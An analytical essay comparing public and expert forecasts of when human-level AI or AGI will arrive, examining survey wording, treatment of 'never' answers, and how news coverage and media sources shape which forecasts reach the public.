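The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index gives two different figures for the experts' forecast in the first row. Its opening highlights list 80% of work hours, but the chapter later gives 18%, which matches LEAP's own report. The 80% is evidently a misprint, and it makes the gap seventy percentage points instead of eight.

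The public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts with a clear direction, more in 21%, and about the same in the rest. Those 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, because Murphy and colleagues counted each year and each percentile separately. The two groups' forecasts also overlap heavily. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time.

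The exceptions include some short-range forecasts, in which the public expected faster progress than experts did. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 2.5% of new drug sales in 2027, while experts expected 1.6%, although the experts' figure for 2040 was much higher. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the public expected that three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by 2031, compared with 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

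Murphy and colleagues found a three-point gap between the public and experts, but it is little evidence that the public expects advanced AI sooner. Their survey described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The public's average answer was 26%, and the experts' was 23%. Many readers took these figures as the chance of rapid progress, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the form asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the world. Someone sure that progress will be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". The author also suspects that many respondents misread the question because it was so long.

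*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group, including the public, expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030.

### Throwing out "never"

The Swedish survey and AIMS both let people answer "never". The Swedish team kept those answers in its results. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), AIMS left them out before calculating its median dates.

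The Swedish data show how much this matters. The middle column below gives the published answers to the question about machines doing all jobs, with the first two periods combined. The right-hand column gives the same answers, excluding everyone who said "never".

| When machines will do all jobs as well as humans | Everyone | Without "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 17% |
| 6 to 10 years | 8.3% | 29% |
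| 11 to 15 years | 6.7% | 24% |
| 16 to 20 years | 3.1% | 11% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 19% |
| Never | 71.6% | – |

In the middle column, the median answer is "never". In the right-hand column, 46% of people expect the event within ten years and 70% within fifteen, so the median falls between 11 and 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. A newspaper could print either "Most Swedes say AI will never match human workers" or "Swedes expect AI to match human workers in the late 2030s". The late 2030s is earlier than the researchers' forecast of 2047 for HLMI, and nearly eighty years earlier than their forecast of 2116 for full automation of labour, which more closely matches the Swedish question.

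It is legitimate to leave out people who answered "never", as long as readers know. The resulting date assumes that the AI will arrive, as LEAP's date for AGI does. But the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the chance of arrival next to its date, while readers who see only "two years" from AIMS can't correct for the people left out.

How much the AIMS date would change depends on how many people said "never". If a fifth of the sample did, the median for the whole sample would be five eighths of the way through the dated answers, ordered from earliest to latest, instead of halfway. That could add a few years. If more than half said "never", there would be no median date.

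A yes-or-no question also hides uncertainty. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 40% chance that machines will ever do all jobs as well as people. On Zhang and Dafoe's form she could write 10%, 20% and 35% for the three years. On the Swedish form she would have to choose between "will" and "will not", and would probably tick "will not". She would then count as a "never" despite her 40% estimate. The form also had no box for "don't know", so some of the 71.6% probably had no firm view.

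Far fewer people choose "never" when it is one option in a long list. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a poll of 2,000 American adults from autumn 2025, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that led a 2023 campaign for a pause in AI development. Respondents read descriptions of "Expert-level AI", which can do a wide range of tasks as well as skilled human experts, and "Superhuman AI", which is much the same as superintelligence. For each, they could say that it already existed, choose one of five periods from "1-2 years" to "more than 20 years", or answer "never" or "not sure".

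Respondents expected Superhuman AI much later than Expert-level AI, and very few said that either would never come. On a separate question about how the technology would be developed, 75% thought that Expert-level AI would be developed, and 67% thought that Superhuman AI would be.

The wording of the American survey may help explain the contrast with Sweden's 28.4%. Expert-level AI has to do research, diagnose patients and draft contracts, but not every job. The American respondents had also just read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on it, which makes it harder to answer "never". And those who doubted that it would be developed had to say that something would prevent it, which people may be reluctant to say even if they think the technology is a long way off.

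However, the descriptions did not fully determine the answers. Respondents read that many AI researchers think Superhuman AI could follow Expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents agreed.

### A coin toss in the first box

Zhang and Dafoe avoided the problem of "never" by asking for percentages, but someone with no idea when human-level AI will arrive may write 50% for the first year on the form to mean "who knows?" They may then write larger numbers for the later years, because the chance that it has arrived by a given date can only rise over time. A large group of such people would give 50% for the first year on the form, whatever year the researchers had chosen. If the form had started at five years instead of ten, the public's date might have been 2023.

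The 2018 answers fit this pattern. The median for 2028 was 54%, and the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 70%, centered on 50%. But people who had thought hard about the question and disagreed with one another could produce the same numbers.

Better evidence comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the American public about when AI might have experiences of its own. In one part, each group guessed how researchers and the public would answer. Some respondents gave a percentage for a fixed date, and others gave a date for a fixed probability. Three of the four median guesses in the percentage version were exactly 50%. Two of those three came from the AI researchers, so people who know a lot about AI also default to the midpoint.

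If a survey asks for a year instead, a few extreme answers can distort the mean. The public's own guesses had a median of 2050 but a mean of 2118, because a few people named years in the very distant future. The date a journalist reports as simply "the average" could therefore differ by almost seventy years, depending on whether it is the median or the mean.

AI researchers gave later dates for HLMI when asked for percentages than on the other form of the question, so asking for percentages does not always lead to earlier dates. The form probably matters most for people without a settled view, who are likely to be more common in a survey of the public than in a survey of specialists.

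### What people thought they were dating

Different definitions may also help explain the thirty-five-year gap between the public and the experts, since Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were forecasting an easier milestone than the researchers were in 2016. One of GovAI's two reasons for doubting that this explains much is that the gap seemed too large to come from wording. That argument is weaker now that AI Impacts has found a difference of about seventy years between forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same thing.

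The other ground is a pilot survey from July 2017, in which Americans gave similarly early forecasts, with a median probability of 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037. GovAI presents this as a test of the definition used in the 2016 expert survey. But the definition it quotes from the pilot describes computers that can "operate with the intelligence of an average human being", which is much easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pilot therefore cannot rule out the effect of the definition.

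In 2019, the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* asked AI researchers about human-level machine intelligence, using a definition close to the one Zhang and Dafoe had given the public. The researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016, when the definition was harder to meet. The easier definition did not bring their forecast anywhere near the public's 2026, so most of the gap in 2018 probably came from who was answering or how they used the survey form.

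The Sentience Institute deliberately left the terms in AIMS undefined to record what people already understood by them. Respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although many researchers use the two terms almost interchangeably. Perhaps respondents took "general" to mean a program that can talk about anything, which would have described ChatGPT in the summer of 2023.

In the AIMS survey, 30% of respondents thought that AGI was already here, as the entertainment website BroBible reported. BroBible described AGI as AI that can perform any task a human can, but the respondents had never seen that description, so they may have had something much weaker in mind.

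Answers of "already exists" pull the median down sharply. For a similar question about sentient AI, the Sentience Institute counted them as zero years. If it did the same for AGI, 30% of the sample was at zero, and only another 20% had to say two years or less for the median to be two. The result would barely distinguish someone who thinks ChatGPT is AGI from someone who expects a machine to take over most office work by 2025, even though only the second person expects a great change.

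Wording seems to have affected the Swedish answers as well. More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do all jobs as well as humans (28.4%). At least one respondent in twenty must therefore have expected superintelligent machines but not machines that could do every job. This is odd, since a machine clever enough to escape all human control ought to be able to learn ordinary jobs. Respondents may have thought of nurses and plumbers when they read "all types of jobs", and of films when they read "superintelligent machines".

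Similarly, Fors Connolly and colleagues think that asking about jobs may have made their respondents more sceptical. They note that their question resembles the AI Impacts question about full automation. This comparison makes the Swedes' doubts look less extreme, because their answers seem very far from the researchers' date for HLMI but much closer to the researchers' date for full automation.

### Who was answering

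LEAP's public sample is not typical of the country. Murphy and colleagues drew most of its 1,400 members from people who had taken part in the institute's earlier projects, some of which required serious effort over several weeks. The first round had few older Republicans and few people with no more than a high school education, so the team recruited more of both, then weighted the answers to match the US population on age, sex, race, income, education and party. This weighting can't correct for members being the kind of people who enjoy filling in long forecasting surveys.

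These people also see background information and past figures before they make a forecast, and they can win prizes for accuracy. In the first three waves, the median member spent 29 minutes on each survey. LEAP therefore records what engaged Americans think after considering some relevant numbers, while AIMS recorded how people responded to the abbreviation "AGI" alone. Both measure public opinion, but LEAP is not a reliable guide to what a voter would say if asked without preparation.

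Carelessness does not seem to explain why LEAP's public expects slower progress. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected more progress.

Knowledge of AI has no consistent effect on the dates people expect either. In 2018, Americans with computing or engineering degrees gave human-level AI a 73% chance of arriving by 2068, compared with 88% among other Americans. Among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to expect it slightly later.

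In the Bryson Gillette poll, whether people who knew more about AI were more likely to expect Expert-level AI depended on how the pollsters measured knowledge. Among people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 86% thought that Expert-level AI would be developed, compared with 59% of those who scored badly. But people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were a little less likely than average to think so. A better-informed public would therefore not necessarily move towards either earlier or later dates.

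LEAP still deserves the most weight on whether the public expects AI sooner or later than experts do, because both groups answer the same precise questions at the same time. On its evidence, Americans now expect AI to advance and spread more slowly than experts do, with a gap of seven years on the milestone closest to an arrival date. Although they expect AI later, they also expect less good to come of it. In the spring 2026 wave, 42% of the public predicted a positive overall effect on the United States over twenty years, against 57.5% of experts.

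### Did the experts catch up with the public?

The surveys in which the public gave early dates are mostly older than the others, and experts have since changed their forecasts. By 2023, the AI Impacts date for HLMI had moved fourteen years earlier, which closed that much of the thirty-five-year gap between the researchers and the public Zhang and Dafoe surveyed. Metaculus users moved their forecasts much further.

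In November 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues gave a range of 35% to 65% for AI matching the best human specialists before 2028. The 54% that ordinary Americans gave for 2028 is close to the middle of that range.

The forecasters of 2026 were responding to measurements of AI's effect on AI research that nobody could have made in 2018, so their forecast doesn't necessarily mean that the public saw something the experts missed. The forecast also leaves out physical work, which the 2018 definition included. Robotics still lags behind, as 80,000 Hours notes, so AI could meet the forecasters' definition in 2027 without meeting the 2018 one.

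No one can judge the 2018 forecast yet either. Machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person had not arrived by the end of 2026, but a forecast of even odds is not wrong just because the event has not happened. The AIMS forecast is even harder to judge because the survey never defined AGI. Its two-year period ended in the summer of 2025. A respondent could say that she was right, or she could point to the NVIDIA head's announcement in September 2026 that AGI had arrived and say that she was only a year off.

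If the public had foresight about AI, it should also do well on questions with clear answers, and so far it has not. AI's FrontierMath score in September 2026 was far above what LEAP's public had expected by 2030, while the experts' forecast missed by less. The public's forecast for the longest software task at the end of 2026 was out of date by May. Todd's wider review of forecasts supports the same conclusion. These are not the same people who answered in 2018, but their forecasts give little reason to think that the public is especially good at judging how fast AI will advance.

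People may tend to give even odds for whatever date comes first on the form, which would explain the 2018 result at least as well as foresight does. Respondents with that habit would look far-sighted whenever progress sped up. A survey from 1998 with the same question would help to tell the two explanations apart. If Americans then had also thought human-level AI about as likely as not within ten years, the 2018 respondents would deserve no credit for foresight.

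Experts may since have come to expect human-level AI sooner than the public does. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked the same people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. Nine months is a short period, and the scale measures AI's impact rather than when it will arrive. But if experts' views have been shifting faster than the public's since 2018, the public could have gone from expecting human-level AI sooner than experts to expecting it later, without changing its own forecast. Asking a new sample Zhang and Dafoe's question, word for word, would be a cheap way to find out.

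## Does the public know what experts think?

The public could give the same date for human-level AI as experts do without knowing what experts think. A man who has never seen an expert forecast might say 2050 because it is a round number, and match the median year from LEAP's experts by luck. A woman who has read the LEAP results might say 2030 because she finds the experts too cautious. Comparing only the dates would wrongly suggest that he knows the experts' views better than she does.

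People can be right about AI by this kind of luck. In *What does the public think about AI*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) found that many Americans thought AI models were good at maths and bad at sounding empathetic, which was almost the opposite of the truth at the time. AI has since become extremely good at maths, so anyone who gave that answer in 2024 and has learned nothing since is now right about at least the maths.

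A survey can show whether people know when experts expect AGI only by asking them for those dates, and no published survey seems to have done so. LEAP comes close. In it, the Forecasting Research Institute asks panelists when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. But that question is about what the panel will conclude in the future, after seeing what machines can do by then, so a panelist could answer it without knowing what experts expect today.

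Even specialists can confuse a forecast of events with a forecast of opinions. The institute revised both its first LEAP report and its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, because the question about "rapid" progress had been misread.

In the poll by Dupont and colleagues, 44% of Americans said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence. People who did not know this are unlikely to know when experts expect superintelligence, although awareness of the companies' goal has probably grown since 2024.

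### What each group thinks the other expects

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the survey about when AI might have experiences of its own, comes closest to directly measuring whether the public knows what experts think. In May 2024, 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults gave their own forecasts and guessed the median forecast of each group.

| Who guessed | Whose forecast | Chance by 2034: guess | Chance by 2034: real answer | Year for a 50% chance: guess | Year for a 50% chance: real answer |
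|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | AI researchers | 50% | 25% | 2035 | 2050 |
| Public | Public | 40% | 30% | 2050 | 2050 |
| AI researchers | Public | 50% | 30% | 2040 | 2050 |
| AI researchers | AI researchers | 50% | 25% | 2050 | 2050 |

The public and AI researchers made nearly the same forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, with a median of 2050 in both groups. But the typical member of the public thought that researchers expected it in 2035, fifteen years earlier than the researchers' median forecast.

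The years are better evidence than the percentages, since people who have no idea tend to write 50%. But a few people named very distant years, which raised the public's mean guess of the researchers' forecast to 2076, so the team's significance test, which uses means, makes the guesses look too late. The middle half of the guesses ran from 2030 to 2050, so at least three quarters of people named the correct year or an earlier one, and the typical error was to guess too early.

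Each group also thought that the other expected such AI sooner. On average, the public guessed that researchers would put the chance by 2034 at 48% and that the public would put it at 44%, while researchers guessed 53% for the public and 44% for their colleagues. The average guesses of years differ in the same direction. A habit of answering 50% doesn't easily explain this, because it should affect a person's guesses about both groups equally. Perhaps the public assumes that people who build AI are optimistic about it, and researchers assume that films have led the public to expect it soon.

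Each group's median guess of its own group's forecast year was correct, but this may not show much knowledge either. People who assume that others think as they do will repeat their own forecasts, and in a large enough sample the median of those guesses will be correct.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) describes a similar exercise in which experts forecast what share of citizens, ten years after the first digital mind, would believe that digital minds exist. The experts then guessed their group's median answer. Their guesses were 4 to 8 percentage points too low, and none of the errors was statistically significant. However, the actual medians were all between 55% and 66%, so an expert who knew nothing about her colleagues' views and guessed 50% would also have been fairly close.

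Experts may misjudge the public on simpler matters too. The Pew Research Center asked experts and the public how often Americans interact with AI. Pew's Eileen Yam told Robert Wiblin in an interview that nearly 80% of experts thought people in the United States did so several times a day or more, compared with 27% of the public. The experts may be right, because people do not always notice when a product uses AI. Wiblin had mistaken the share of experts for a share of the public, remembering the result as experts believing that 70% of people regularly used ChatGPT or something similar.

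### Would people guess AGI dates any better?

The 2024 survey is a reasonable guide to AGI, partly because its team recruited researchers from a list of authors at the leading AI conferences, as AI Impacts does. The experts whose views the public had to guess therefore resemble those behind the best-known AGI forecasts. The question formats were also familiar.

But predicting conscious machines is different from predicting AGI, because a person can expect AGI by 2030 and still think that no machine will ever feel anything. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, and the median researcher gave 10%. The team could not tell whether the wrong guesses came from the form of the question or from something peculiar to the subject.

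Few people are likely to have heard an expert's date for conscious AI, so most respondents probably relied on a general impression of what AI researchers are like. Many have heard at least one date for AGI, often from the head of a company. If they take that date for the typical expert view, they would guess that experts expect AGI in the next few years, and the error could exceed fifteen years. Those who have read about a survey of researchers might guess quite well. The 2024 results make an early guess more likely than a late one, but they give little idea of how early it would be.

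It is also unclear what the correct answer would be. In 2024, a quarter of the AI researchers thought conscious AI would reach a 50% chance of existing by 2034 or sooner, while another quarter thought it wouldn't reach that chance until 2100 or later. A member of the public who guessed 2035 was wrong about the median but chose a date many researchers would accept. Expert opinion on AGI is similarly divided. Someone who answers "they disagree by decades" understands it better than someone who answers "2050", but a survey question that accepts only a single year can't record the better answer.

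A good survey of what the public thinks experts predict would have to specify which experts. Researchers could ask people to guess when scientists who publish on AI expect advanced AI to arrive, then ask the same about the heads of AI companies, and let them give a range or say that they don't know. If most people gave the same answer for both groups, they probably wouldn't be distinguishing between the two groups' views.

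What people believe experts think is worth measuring partly because it can change their own views. According to the gateway belief model in psychology, people who learn that scientists agree on something become more likely to believe it themselves and then to support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus raised support for AI. Using such messages to change views on AGI dates would first require a consensus among experts on those dates.

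### Whom people trust and whom they hear

People's sources of information offer a clue to which experts they have in mind. In the autumn 2025 poll by Bryson Gillette, Americans' main sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news and science communicators. For guidance on AI safety, they most trusted international bodies and AI researchers at universities. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which summarises the poll, reports that 69% most trusted AI researchers or international bodies. AI companies and their leaders scored much lower, but the 69% combines several answers, so it can't be compared directly with the score for any single group.

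In GovAI's 2018 survey, conducted before ChatGPT's release, 50% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop and manage AI in the public interest. No other group scored higher, though the US military came within a percentage point.

These two lists can both be accurate because one names channels, such as social media, and the other names speakers, such as university researchers. A professor can reach millions of people through a newspaper or a video, but that depends on whom journalists quote and whose posts spread, and she competes with company leaders who are already famous. People may therefore hear about AGI mostly from the speakers they trust least. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes most of the AI leaders "with the loudest microphones" as claiming that superintelligence is imminent.

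In the autumn 2025 poll, 49% of respondents expected Expert-level AI within two years. This is closer to what company leaders say than to what academics say in surveys, even though the respondents trusted academics more. They may never have come across an academic's forecast. They may also assume that academics expect AGI as soon as companies do, which would fit the early guesses about conscious AI. Or they may not have relied on anyone's forecast, and just reacted to the poll's description of the technology.

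Trust also varies with how much people know. The 15% who scored lowest on Bryson Gillette's quiz trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as university researchers, so a company's prediction that advanced AI will arrive soon may be most persuasive to the people least able to check it. The 17% who were content for companies to develop Expert-level AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible were more likely than others to get information from AI companies.

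About one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was higher among people who had never used AI (35%), but also among those who did best on the quiz (26%) and those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30%). People who trust nobody could know what experts expect and still disregard it.

All these answers are about whom people trust on safety, and they may trust different people on dates. A voter might want a university scientist to decide whether a model is dangerous, but think an engineer at OpenAI knows better when the next one will be ready.

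People can now also ask a chatbot what experts think, but few would fully rely on the answer. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 76% of Americans said they could trust information generated by AI only some of the time or hardly ever. Many also seem willing to believe that AI is important. Yam told Wiblin that 36% of Americans thought AI was a bigger deal than it was made out to be, while 21% thought it was a smaller one.

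### Hopes are not dates

The best-known comparison of experts and the public is about their hopes for AI. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. It asked both groups whether AI would have a positive effect on various parts of life in the United States over the next twenty years. Pew published the results in 2025, and Stanford HAI reproduces them. Some are shown below.

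| Area | Experts expecting a positive effect | Public expecting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

Pew's figures represent only the experts who replied. Pew did not weight their answers because nobody has a reliable count of the whole profession. But the fifty-point gap on jobs is probably too wide for sampling problems to explain all of it.

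Pew asked everyone whether AI's effects over the same twenty-year period would be good. An expert who expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2043 could both answer "positive". An office worker could answer "negative" whether she thinks AI will take her job next year or will never be much use. The gap between expert and public answers therefore doesn't show that the public expects little from AI, or that it hasn't heard how soon experts expect AGI.

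Pew Research Center also asked about expectations, and its *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports that the public and experts were far apart on how likely AI was to raise productivity and to think on its own. These answers are closer to a timeline, but a single 20-year period can't separate people who expect a change soon from people who expect it near the end.

In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, how hopeful a group was about AI did not track how soon it expected AI to advance. Superforecasters and experts gave almost the same median year for AGI, but 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States, compared with 57.5% of experts. The public expected slower progress on software tasks than experts did, but about two thirds of each group thought AI would make people worse at forming personal relationships.

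Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, measured expectations of AI separately from attitudes toward it. They surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", and rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development was and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. Experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and felt more positive about them.

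The public in that study therefore differed from the experts in both expectations and attitudes. Experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when judging a development overall. An expert and a member of the public who agreed on how likely, risky and beneficial a development was could still disagree about whether to welcome it, and telling the public the experts' dates would not remove that disagreement.

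## Whose forecasts reach the news, and what is lost in the headline?

No published study seems to have gone through a large sample of news stories about AI and recorded each forecast arrival year, who gave it and whether a probability came with it. Researchers have counted the people journalists quote, the companies in headlines and the share of stories with a negative tone. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on AI discourse is still fairly rare.

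Any claim that the public mostly hears dates predicted by company leaders therefore relies on indirect evidence. This evidence comes from studies of news sources and from tracing individual forecasts to the stories that reported them.

### Whom journalists quote

Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets, using both counts and close reading. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. Companies supplied 33% of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Universities supplied 17%, and government supplied about a sixth as many sources as companies. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles.

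The Reuters Institute, the Oxford journalism research centre that published the study, misstated one of these figures when it announced the results. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* gives 33% as the share of articles based on industry sources, but it was the share of sources who came from industry. An article can quote several people, so industry sources could appear in far more than a third of the articles.

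*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI from three US newspapers, The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, including whom each one cited and whether it stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks. Three quarters of the articles cited someone from a company.

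| Whom the article cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 155 | 51.0% | 30.3% |
| Experts outside companies | 134 | 43.3% | 34.3% |
| Government and politicians | 35 | 14.3% | 62.9% |
| Former company staff | 32 | 31.3% | 56.3% |
| Activists | 8 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Many articles belong in more than one row of the table, and at least 81 cited both company staff and outside experts. Tone varied more with whether a source had a stake in the technology. Of the 52 articles that cited only people invested in the AI product under discussion, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 articles that cited nobody invested in it. "Invested" here includes university researchers describing systems they had built, which helps explain why the first two rows are so similar.

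The sources may not have caused the difference in tone. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, and one investigating police surveillance will call an activist. Some journalists also supplied the criticism themselves. In The New York Times, 38% of the articles that cited only invested people still stressed costs, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

Readers of these three newspapers would have seen very few dates for AGI that year. Nine in ten articles focused on the present, and only five were entirely about the future. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and journalists who used them tended to criticise them as hype.

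Professors quoted in the news may also have ties to industry. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) examined coverage of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, according to Google Scholar, in 34 British and 80 American news outlets since 1980. The 16% of academics who had industry ties received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 had never appeared in the news.

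A statistical model estimated that academics with industry ties received about 35 times as many mentions as other academics in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States. These multiples are very uncertain. Only 20 of the British academics had industry ties, and twelve people in the two countries received 64.1% of all mentions, so a couple of famous names could change the result a lot. Companies also like to hire academics who are already well known. Because everyone in the sample had an academic email address, the study did not measure how often journalists quoted company heads such as Sam Altman.

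Interviews with British technology journalists suggest why the news keeps quoting the same people. Reporters on tight deadlines return to those who reliably give them a usable quote, and some admitted to taking quotes from press releases or other outlets' stories. A forecast could spread this way without anyone asking the forecaster whether she still believes it.

The ten scholars *mentioned* most often in the news received at least 70% of the mentions in both Britain and the United States. The ten most *cited* scholars received only 7.5% in Britain and 3.6% in the United States, and no relationship was found between citations and mentions. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), though written by specialists on the news, mistakenly gives the 70% share to the ten most cited. This error makes it seem that journalists call the academics whom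 other academics rate most highly.

### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues studied 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They used software that labels the parts of a situation described in the text, such as who is giving a warning and what it is about. Coverage increased tenfold after the launch. Experts and political leaders became more prominent, and journalists linked AI more closely with danger.

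Companies remained prominent too. Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, collected 10,902 headlines from November 2022 to March 2023 and counted the words in the 7,989 left after cleaning. "Google" appeared 476 times, "Microsoft" 441, "job" 172 and "ethic" 52. Neither "expert" nor "researcher" was among the thirty most common words. These counts do not show whom the stories quoted, because a headline with "Google" in it may be about a lawsuit or a share price.

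Brazilian news outlets covered AI company leaders themselves. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, used software to sort 3,560 articles from July 2023 to February 2024 into topics by their vocabulary. One topic, OpenAI's dismissal and reinstatement of Altman, had 143 articles, while health care had 86. The most common four-word phrase in the collection was "The New York Times", partly because Brazilian outlets license its articles and report on its coverage. A forecast in an American newspaper can therefore reach Brazilian readers with the original article's omissions.

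Counting arrival dates would not be difficult. For each story, researchers would need to record the year, the milestone, the speaker's employer, and whether the headline and the text kept the probability. They could code a few hundred stories by hand, as Vicsek and colleagues did, or use language models for a larger sample. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 articles. The closest study under way may be *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026), which examines the experts quoted in five newspapers and what they claimed. Its preliminary results describe changes in the experts' type, nationality and gender.

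### 2047 without 2116

Surveys of researchers get into the news. According to AI Impacts, the paper on its first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. AI Impacts' 2023 survey made the news twice, for different reasons.

The first time was in January 2024, when the team released a preprint, a version not yet reviewed by a journal. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. These headlines were about how dangerous AI might be, so readers would not have learned from them when anyone expected it to match human workers.

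The second time was in 2025, when a journal published the paper. Some coverage presented the results as new, with 2047 in the headline and no mention of 2116. But the answers dated from October 2023, and AI Impacts had since run another survey. The forecast had moved by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a reader in 2025 had little reason to assume that researchers still expected 2047.

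Leaving out 2116, the date for full automation of labour, was more serious because it hid the seventy-year gap between the survey's two dates. Analysts had left it out before journalists did. Adamczewski points out that earlier analyses showed only the question about tasks, and he recommends combining it with the question about labour. A reporter who relied on the main chart would have missed the later date, although the paper's abstract gives both.

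An editor has a reason to report only one of the two dates. A headline reading "AI will do every task by 2047 and every job by 2116" looks like a mistake, and explaining the gap takes several paragraphs about how surveys work. Of the two dates, only 2047 is one that many readers can expect to live to see.

### How a vote became a chance

LEAP's experts forecast that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" to describe AI progress by 2030. Before the figure reached the news, the Forecasting Research Institute changed its meaning in its report, presenting it as a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. The institute said this scenario matched "some of" the claims company leaders had made.

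Gizmodo went further and treated a prediction about how people would vote as the odds that Amodei, Musk and Altman were right. It reported that experts gave "the tech leaders' timeline" only a 23% chance of happening.

The share of a panel expected to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panelist thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if progress were slower. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should predict a vote of about 36% (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20). She should predict a vote of 23% only if she gives rapid progress about a 4% chance. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* gives a similar example. If many respondents misread the question, as that paper's author suspects, the average of 23% combines answers to two different questions,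 and nobody can now separate those answers.

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on a forum popular with people concerned about AI, had started the dispute in November 2025 with *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard first objected that panelists had no option slower than the "slow" scenario, in which AI completes about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard suspected that this made fast progress seem normal. One of the report's authors replied that the wording "best matching" allowed people who expected less to choose "slow", and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

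Bouchard put the chance of the slow scenario's capabilities arriving by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. That now looks much too low, at least for software. By May 2026, METR had estimated that a model could complete tasks of about three hours 80% of the time, and the scenario requires only about a 50% success rate on eight-hour jobs. But the poor forecast doesn't weaken Bouchard's point about the wording.

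The institute accepted that it had misdescribed the answers, and by December 2 it had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Gizmodo's story still describes the figure as a chance.

The institute sensibly asked about votes because in 2030 it can count how many panelists choose each scenario and score the predictions, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also complained that critics had focused on a single figure when several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. But that figure was for a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer, and the institute had mentioned it twice in its own announcement, so it is understandable that journalists chose it over the forecast for electricity demand.

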